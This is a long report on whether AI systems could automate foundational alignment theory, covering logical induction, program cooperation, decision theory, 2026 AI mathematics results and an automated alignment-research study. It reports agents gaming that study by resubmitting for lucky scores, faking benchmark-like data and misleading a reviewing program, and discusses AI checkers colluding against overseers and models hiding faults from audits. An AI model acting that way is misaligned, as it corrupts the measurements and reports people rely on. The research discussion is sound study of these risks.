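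The time available could depend as much on political choices as on the technology. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time different levels of political will would give for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and action by the US government alone one to three. A leading company that used its lead over competitors might have two to nine months. In the worst case, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

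The theory in the worked example takes 1.9 years, so it would fit into the ten years and perhaps into the one to three. It would not fit into nine months at any AI speed, because the human part alone takes a year. Redwood Research thinks AI systems at the level of top experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. If the AI worked at 30 times human speed, people would have to finish their part in about five months for all the work to fit into nine.

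Redwood Research is more optimistic about the period after a full handover. It guesses that, with a lead of about a month, AI systems that start out in good shape would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But this guess assumes that people have already made those systems trustworthy on work that nobody can check, and premise 3 is about whether people can do that.

### How much labour developers would spend

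Premise 4 also requires developers to devote enough of their AI labour to theory. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI systems for safety work. But no company has committed to a specific fraction of its AI labour, according to the description of the episode, *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*. Competition could make it hard to divert much of that labour from building stronger AI.

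In an earlier debate, Christiano expected alignment to receive 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risk appeared, while his opponent expected 1% to 5%. Christiano also expected concern about the risk to delay AI by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle. His opponent worried more that money and time would be hard to turn into useful alignment research at all.

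In the worked example, giving foundational theory a small share of the labour would do little harm. With a hundred copies instead of a thousand, the parallel part would take ten weeks instead of one. It would take as long as the 1.9-year chain only if there were around ten copies. Foundational theory could still end up with that few, because it would have to compete for labour with experimental alignment work, where progress is easier to measure.

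Extra computing power also can't replace the few people who can judge the theory, and they would have many other demands on their time during a takeoff. Carlsmith thinks that slowing AI development would remain extremely important even if companies automated alignment research, because trying to do that research during an intelligence explosion would be so dangerous.

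## Proving a stated claim and finding the right claim to prove

In the worked example of a serial chain, the total stayed above a year at any AI speed because the chain included one year of human judgement. How much of agent foundations needs such judgement depends on how people check its results. Most work in the field consists of a problem statement and a proof or construction that answers it. The problem statement gives the definitions and success conditions that turn a vague question into one with a checkable answer. Mathematicians have strong methods for checking proofs, but no comparable method for checking whether a definition captures what people meant.

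### Sorting research by how people check it

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds. One is "number-go-up" research, in which good work improves a clear measurement. Another is "normal science", in which people ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing or whether a hypothesis fits the data. He thinks scientists have answered such questions well because they can keep correcting their ideas with experiments and check the mathematics with formal methods. Fields that lack these advantages seem to do worse. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments. Carlsmith counts mathematics and logic as normal science because people have a decent record of judging whether a proof is correct, even without a computer.

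The third kind is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates. He thinks people have made progress in these areas but disagree more widely and for longer than they do in the sciences.

Carlsmith classifies work as conceptual research based on how people can check it, regardless of how much skill it takes. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Even a routine memo on AI strategy counts if people have to act on it before they can test it.

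Conceptual research can also become empirical as technology improves. Carlsmith says that early proposals for using AI to help people oversee AI were conceptual, but would have counted as empirical if researchers could have tested them right away. This gives some reason to defer, since a question that people can only argue about today may be testable in a few years. The reason is weaker for questions about trusting a much smarter successor, because the decisive test may come too late.

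Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sorts alignment work by what it would take to automate it. Empirical research is designing and running experiments once the goal is set. Conceptual research is working out what the goal should be, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. He counts designing metrics and benchmarks as conceptual research, even though researchers now do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part.

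So a project can be easy to check in Carlsmith's scheme and still depend on an earlier conceptual choice about what to measure. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a recommendation system that is supposed to benefit its users. If the company leaves "benefit" undefined and measures time spent on the platform, content that makes people angry or addicted can score well. Any engineer can verify that the score went up, but that doesn't show that users are better off.

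Definitions in agent foundations have the same role as the metric in this example. Carlsmith lists the 2016 paper on logical induction as conceptual research, but he adds in a footnote that results people can prove don't count as conceptual. He does count the judgement that a piece of mathematics adequately captures an intuitive idea, because no proof can establish it.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematics. Probability theory deals well with uncertainty about coin tosses, but it gives odd results for facts you could work out by thinking. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and anyone who follows this rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. A reasoner who hasn't done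 the calculation should give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. On day n the reasoner sets a price ℙₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every mathematical sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means 75% confidence. A slow deductive process publishes theorems, and Dₙ is the set published by day n. Traders buy and sell shares based on the prices.

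Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the most she could have lost before then is $49.50, the cost of 99 shares. By day 1,000 she has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000. Her profit grows without limit, while her risk was limited. The paper calls this exploiting the market.

For the general definition, let Tᵢ be the trader's orders on day i, which may depend on the prices so far. Let 𝕎 be any way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems in Dₙ and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Then consider every value that the trader's holdings, including cash, could have on any day:

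$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

The trader exploits the prices if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out her strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them. The main theorem is that for every process of deduction, some computer program produces prices that satisfy the criterion.

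The hardest part of the proof concerns sentences about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders then profit by buying it at any price under 50 cents, when it is true, and by selling it at any higher price, when it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader and looks each day for prices at which the large trader has no reason to trade.

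Many other results are proved by describing a trader who would get rich if the result were false. For example, the price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, which the criterion rules out. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof of this pattern exists. The price of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" on day n still approaches $1 as n grows, even though day n may come long before anyone could finish running the program on n.

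None of this proves that the criterion is the right definition of good reasoning. The paper says it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so the researchers collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from one. They designed the criterion to secure only two of them: a computer can calculate the beliefs, and nobody can exploit them in practice. They then proved that ten more follow, including confidence that matches the actual rate of success and trust in one's own future beliefs. Since nobody built those ten properties into the criterion, it probably captures something real about good reasoning.

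The criterion adapts an older defense of ordinary probability theory. Bruno de Finetti and others argued that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. That standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker can beat you just by knowing one theorem that you don't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the standard but allow only betting strategies that can be computed efficiently. They chose the limit on computing time partly for convenience, and a stricter limit would give a faster but less capable reasoner.

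Five of the seventeen properties are missing or doubtful. One is that confidence in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more instances of it. Earlier work had proved that no computable method can combine this with some of the other properties, which settled part of the argument about the definition. The program also uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. The paper leaves open how well the program handles the last two properties, one of which is giving sensible answers to questions about impossible situations, such as what would follow if a proven theorem were false.

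The reception of logical induction shows that experts can check a proof without settling how much the result matters. In 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five MIRI results, including an unpublished version of logical induction. It consulted four technical advisers and eight academics, and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced a much larger grant, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, though the funder remained sceptical of the value of MIRI's research.

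### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, but it also has a constructive use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers players that are computer programs able to read each other's code. The paper's program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

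When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let A mean that the first one cooperates and B that the second does, and write □ for "is provable" as before. By the way the programs work,

$$\Box A \to B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box B \to A$$

If there is a proof of "A and B", there is also a proof of each half, so both programs cooperate. This gives

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$$

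The proof system can prove this statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate. No program can take advantage of FairBot, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

The original argument puts no limit on the length of the proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. They checked their results in Lean, software that verifies every step of a formal proof. DupocBot is a FairBot with such a limit, and CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. No opponent can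 exploit DupocBot, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This result answered a published open question, at least for the proof system they chose. They also refuted a published example.

These are all answers to precise questions, but it is less clear which program is best. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious waste, because FairBot could have gained more by defecting. They designed PrudentBot to defect against such a program while still cooperating with itself and with FairBot. But they ran into several obstacles when they tried to define the best program in general.

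It is also unclear whether people should want this kind of cooperation. Barasz and colleagues present it as a success. Duclaux and colleagues use the same mathematics to model collusion, in which AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against the people relying on them. Both groups can accept every theorem, because the theorems don't establish whether the cooperation is desirable.

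### Induction inside the world

Work on naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, has a similar division. One approach gives the predictor an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes a proof that a suitable oracle exists. This is difficult to prove because the oracle's answers must correctly describe a predictor whose behavior depends on those answers. The proof relies on a fixed point, where the answers and the behavior agree. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues research that began with papers from 2015.

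Mathematicians can check a proof that assumes an oracle without deciding whether it solves the original problem. In Soares's box game, the agent lost its prizes if its computing gave off too much heat. An oracle that answers instantly leaves out the physical effects of computing, so a theory built on one may be of little use for understanding that game. Somebody has to decide whether the oracle is a harmless simplification or removes the part of the problem that mattered.

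Researchers also define an agent in competing ways, and Levine sets out two. In one, from economics, an agent has a utility function that scores outcomes, and it picks the actions with the highest expected score. In the other, from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe. For example, an animal that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to get warm. Setting the utility of an observation x to log g(x), where g(x) is the probability the goal gives to x, translates much of the second definition into the first. But only under the second does the agent value information for its own sake. Levine thinks researchers still need definitions of goals and beliefs that are precise enough to measure them in an AI system.

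### Decision theory

The calculations in the dispute over decision theory are easy, but agreement on them has settled very little. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box, but only if it predicted that you would take just the closed box. You can now take the closed box or both boxes.

Causal decision theory counts only what your action causes. If p is the chance that the million is already there, taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars and taking one is worth 1,000,000p, so you should take both. Evidential decision theory treats your action as evidence about the prediction. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the two choices are worth

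$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

so you should take only the closed box. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, also recommends one box, for a different reason. It treats your choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has already worked through, and it asks which output would have the best results everywhere the procedure is used.

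The last two theories differ if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind even when you can see the million.

| Theory | Closed second box | Transparent second box, visibly full |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both | Take both |
| Evidential | Take one | Take both |
| Functional | Take one | Take one |

Supporters of functional decision theory point out that people who follow it usually find the million, while others usually find an empty box. Critics reply that someone looking at a million dollars gains nothing by leaving another thousand behind. Running the experiment with a computer program as the player wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides already agree on how much money the player would get. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by its effects at the time or by the results of being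 the kind of agent that makes it.

Barasz and colleagues compare their game to Newcomb's problem, because a program that reads its opponent's code can predict what the opponent will choose. Their game avoids part of the dispute over Newcomb's problem. A player's choice of which program to submit affects how the opponent acts, so even a causal decision theorist can approve of submitting FairBot. The theorem doesn't show what a player should do in the original problem, where the prediction comes before the choice.

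Functional decision theory also needs a definition of what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output, and no proposed definition is generally accepted yet. A fixed procedure has only one possible output, so any other is impossible. Reasoning about such impossible cases is one of the abilities that logical induction leaves in doubt.

### Wentworth's objection

In an exchange with Carlsmith, Wentworth objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. As an example, he described trying to find out how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Wentworth believes the shorter figure measures how fast the chemicals leave the gap between the cells, mostly by drifting away, and that researchers mistook this for reabsorption.

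Wentworth imagines a scientist who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements, gets the same two numbers, and concludes that biology is messy and results depend on the method. More data of the same kind won't help her until she realizes that one experiment measured something other than what she thought. He argues that if ordinary science needs this kind of insight, training an AI on experimental results and checked proofs won't make it a good scientist unless it also happens to learn conceptual work.

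Carlsmith agrees that science requires a lot of conceptual thinking. His category depends on the tools available for evaluating a claim, regardless of how much insight was needed to come up with it. If an AI suggested that the two experiments had measured different things, biologists could probably design a test. He also finds the objection somewhat reassuring, because if biology requires conceptual thinking, companies that want AI to do biology have a commercial reason to make it good at that kind of thinking.

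Wentworth answered that people can usually verify a missing idea once somebody points it out, but they can't verify an AI's assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks this problem is similar in other fields, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding back. But the difference between fields matters for agent foundations, because a biologist who overlooks an assumption may eventually get an experimental result that doesn't fit. If the list of seventeen properties for reasoning under uncertainty lacks an important eighteenth, every proof in the paper will still be correct, so checking the proofs won't reveal the omission.

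### How much of the field is conceptual

By Carlsmith's definition, the proofs, constructions and impossibility results of agent foundations aren't conceptual research, and they fill most of the pages in a paper like *Logical Induction*. The conceptual part is choosing which concept to define, deciding whether the definition captures it, and judging whether a result about an idealised agent matters for real AI systems. This part is probably a minority of the work on logical induction and cooperating programs, but it is most of what people still disagree about in decision theory.

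Mathematics can inform these judgements. Wyeth and Hutter proved failures in an obvious way of putting AIXI inside its world, which gave researchers a reason to doubt that approach. The ten extra properties of logical induction gave them a reason to take it seriously. However, passing such tests shows only that a proposed definition has the properties somebody thought to ask for.

Carlsmith doubts that this part is as important as many theorists think. He asks how much research that nobody could test or prove went into building rockets and nuclear reactors, and suggests that theory with no testable consequences may be less useful. The comparison is fair for much of alignment but weaker for a theory of when to trust a smarter successor, because people would need that theory before they built the system that could test it.

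AI systems that are excellent at proofs could therefore do most of the research in some parts of agent foundations. That would support premise 2 for those parts, but for premise 3 to hold, people would still need to recognise a good definition when an AI proposed one.

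## How good AI systems are at theory so far

Premise 2 is that AI systems can do foundational theory in the window. For years people could only guess whether this was true. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and several groups tested them on less well-defined research. The systems do far better when somebody has already stated the problem exactly.

### The Riemann hypothesis

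Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how the prime numbers thin out. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let Li(x) be the standard estimate of that number, which is the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upwards,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If C is 1, the estimate is off by at most 28 million, or less than 0.1%.

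The zeta function equals zero at infinitely many complex numbers. Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these numbers all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that their real parts all stay below some θ less than 1, which would limit the error in the estimate to roughly x^θ.

In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally produced a new result on a related problem. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By mid-October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human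 experts had already worked through the proof.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean code long, that he had found with an internal Claude model. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities that develop Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct.

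Alpöge contributed ideas as well as the question. By his account, he saw how two ideas from a simpler setting might combine, and he steered Claude to the part of number theory where they could work. Claude then went far beyond what he had given it. For a sum of length X, it proposed repeating one construction about √X times in a chain, a step he thought would astonish other mathematicians. It also used areas of the subject in which he says he has little mastery.

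*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of the months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof with OpenAI's results from October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence about what an AI system can do alongside a specialist who had planned to work on the problem since his student days. Few people in agent foundations have that kind of preparation.

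### Geometry, quantum computing and fluids

The unit distance problem is easier to picture. Place n points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. An evenly spaced row gives n − 1 pairs, and cleverer arrangements give more. Let u(n) be the largest possible number. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that u(n) grows only slightly faster than n, so that for every δ > 0

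$$u(n) \le n^{1+\delta}$$

once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample. There is thus some fixed δ for which the inequality fails at arbitrarily large n. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered it AI's most significant contribution up to then. Two months later Alpöge announced that Claude had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.

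The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture began as a question about when quantum computers are useful. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether these machines can have an exponential advantage on problems without special structure, and they reduced the question to one about polynomials. Take a polynomial f of degree d whose variables are each 1 or −1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that at least one variable must matter a good deal:

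$$\max_i \, \mathrm{Inf}_i(f) \ge \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{d}\right)^{c}$$

Here Infᵢ(f) measures how much f typically changes when variable i flips, Var(f) measures how much f varies overall, and c is a constant.

In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has verified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it. The proof implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The case is a good model of how deferring to AI might work, because two people did the conceptual work of turning a broad question about quantum speedups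 into an inequality, which an AI system proved years later.

AI systems have also solved problems about fluids. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that mathematicians at OpenAI had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove a harder version, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that their proof takes one of the routes experts had expected. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at different scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

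Tao ranks the November results by how well people have digested them. A readable proof of a blowup for fluids without friction is first. The Navier-Stokes proof is second, since people can read it but it still needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof is last because it exists only as Lean code. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof doesn't answer it. This complaint matters particularly for agent foundations, because engineers who use a theory of trust to build a system need to understand the theory well enough to notice when its assumptions don't hold.

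### Success rates

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often AI systems fail. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides better evidence. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then checks which have been solved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, about sixteen times the rate of the previous record year, which had four. They also resolved more in those six months than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined.

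The count also gives some evidence against the common suspicion that AI systems are mainly good at searching. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. If the suspicion were right, the AI share would be unusually large, because a counterexample is a single object that a fast enough search might find without deep understanding, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

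A ranking by mentions favours problems that are old, well known and exactly stated. A small, young field like agent foundations would hardly appear in it, and a question that nobody has managed to state would not appear at all. The count therefore shows how fast AI systems answer questions that mathematicians have already written down. In *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has sped up discovery, METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated but that the gain was hard to measure. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but METR had no good way to assess the value of the extra papers.

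AI companies also choose what to publish. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. As Willison (2026) understood it, each cost the company less than $2,000 at its listed prices, but he noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026), it withdrew three papers and revised fourteen more within a day. Those seventeen papers are only 2.4% of the total, but specialists had barely begun to read the collection.

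A fixed set of problems avoids this selection. For the First Proof project, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade across the four systems. That is a high rate for research mathematics, but someone relying on these systems to prove a specific theorem would still need a plan in case they failed.

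### Who supplies the definitions

Solving a stated problem now takes very little human effort. Anderson (2026), a working mathematician writing with some bitterness, gives a recipe in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*. The recipe is to find an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to publish, send a language model the link with a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Mathematicians used to spend many hours on examples and failed guesses, and they worked out the right definitions in the process.

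The recipe depends on somebody having stated the problem well. Erdős left hundreds of problems, and AI systems have solved many of them, but he stated some ambiguously. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of the problems, worked out the most sensible version of each. Without that work, an AI system might have proved a version that nobody cared about. The Riemann hypothesis was even better specified, because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted a formal version of it for Mathlib.

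Some mathematicians think this preparatory work is the real achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, with a proof of only a few pages. If this view is right, the number of theorems AI systems prove is a poor guide to how well they would do in a field that mainly produces definitions.

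AI systems write their own definitions and statements. In August, a team of Claude agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic says that people supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and wrote no other mathematics or Lean. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's, and proved them. A proof this long needs many such statements, and a badly chosen one can make later steps unprovable.

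But the intermediate statements were written to prove a fixed final theorem. If an agent wrote one that was too weak, the proof would fail and the agents would find out. In agent foundations, there is often no final theorem to test a definition against. In the work on logical induction, for example, the criterion itself was the result.

Researchers could narrow the difference by giving an AI system the seventeen properties that Garrabrant and colleagues started from and asking for a criterion that satisfies as many as possible, with proofs. This would be a stated problem of the kind AI systems now solve, and they might search through thousands of candidate definitions in a week. People would still have to supply the list and judge whether it was complete, but a list of desired properties is easier to write than a finished definition.

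People also still decide which results matter. The research group Epoch AI maintains a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI systems and, according to its *About FrontierMath*, sorts them into tiers of significance by asking mathematicians for their opinions.

### Alignment research with a score

The closest test of AI systems on alignment itself dates from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working with Anthropic, asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten common faults out of smaller models. These included sycophancy, in which a model abandons a true answer to agree with the user, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

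For each fault the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The study measures progress on benchmark b as

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{\mathrm{optimum}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

so a model that rises from 40% to 70%, where 100% is perfect, has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gains nothing by neglecting one test.

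Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret to check whether the improvements were real.

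For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The human researchers cost $150 an hour and each agent about $4.

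The contest favoured the AI agents, which could learn from repeated attempts, while the human researchers had to submit a method without trying it. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well a method performs. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods on a large scale, and people refine what the systems find.

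Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so at least on these tasks, the agents needed no help deciding where to start.

The agents did need help knowing what counted as success. When they optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the results depended on people assembling a varied set of tests beforehand. The agents also stayed close to the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known approach. When the researchers accepted only methods that a judging model rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the more novel method did worse than the usual one on sycophancy but much better on power-seeking.

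Of 1,601 methods, the researchers excluded 39, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method for another chance at a lucky score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. A rule against benchmark data is fairly easy to enforce because a monitor can read the code, but there is no equivalent rule for an agent that argues persuasively for a poor definition.

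Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ten measurable faults. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is dangerous where success depends on human judgement, because flawed judgement lets errors through. They contrast the ten faults with tasks such as scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Success on most open questions in agent foundations would also depend on human judgement.

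In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had brought that version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is a modest real example of the step Leo Gao worries about, in which one model has to align a stronger one. It worked for ten known faults that an audit can detect, but Gao is concerned about faults that a more capable model can hide.

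### Research without a score

OpenAI's agents are improving fast at machine-learning research. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

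The models were strongest on a well-defined job, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

These weaknesses would do more damage in agent foundations than in most fields. Deconfusion consists largely of discarding first attempts, and Wyeth and Hutter's work on AIXI shows how an obvious first repair can fail for reasons that are hard to find. A model that overrates its own work is also a poor judge of which definitions to keep. A developer could still have one model criticise another, or generate many attempts and discard most of them. The second approach worked for the agents in the Anthropic study because a program scored every attempt.

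Epoch AI's tasks did not test foundational theory, so its results are only indirect evidence of how good AI systems are at it. An AI system might be mediocre at writing research reports but excellent at inventing mathematical concepts. The Riemann proof gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because Claude contributed much more than calculation to it.

### Questions on which experts disagree

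A particular problem for tests in philosophy is that nobody has an answer key. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) addressed this openly in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. One set of their questions has uncontroversial answers, such as what a given decision theory recommends in a particular case. The second set is about what the model itself thinks a person should do in cases where decision theorists disagree.

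The researchers could grade the first set of questions like an exam, but could only describe the models' answers to the second. Those answers varied considerably, and models that scored higher on the first set tended to give answers that leaned more towards evidential decision theory.

That pattern may exist because evidential decision theory is better and more capable models reason well enough to reach that conclusion. Or those models may have been trained on more text by people who favour the theory, or their training may have pushed them towards it for unrelated reasons. The data can't distinguish these explanations unless we already know which theory is right. The models in the study are also long out of date. A 2026 system would presumably do much better on the first set, but even a perfect score there would not support its opinions on the second.

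The same limit applies to any test of conceptual alignment research. An examiner can check whether a model understands the Löbian obstacle, finds the error in a flawed argument, or knows which of the seventeen properties logical induction lacks. Good results would show that the model has learned the field well, but not that it could produce the next concept the field needs. An examiner who already had that concept would not need the model to produce it.

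### How fast the gap is closing

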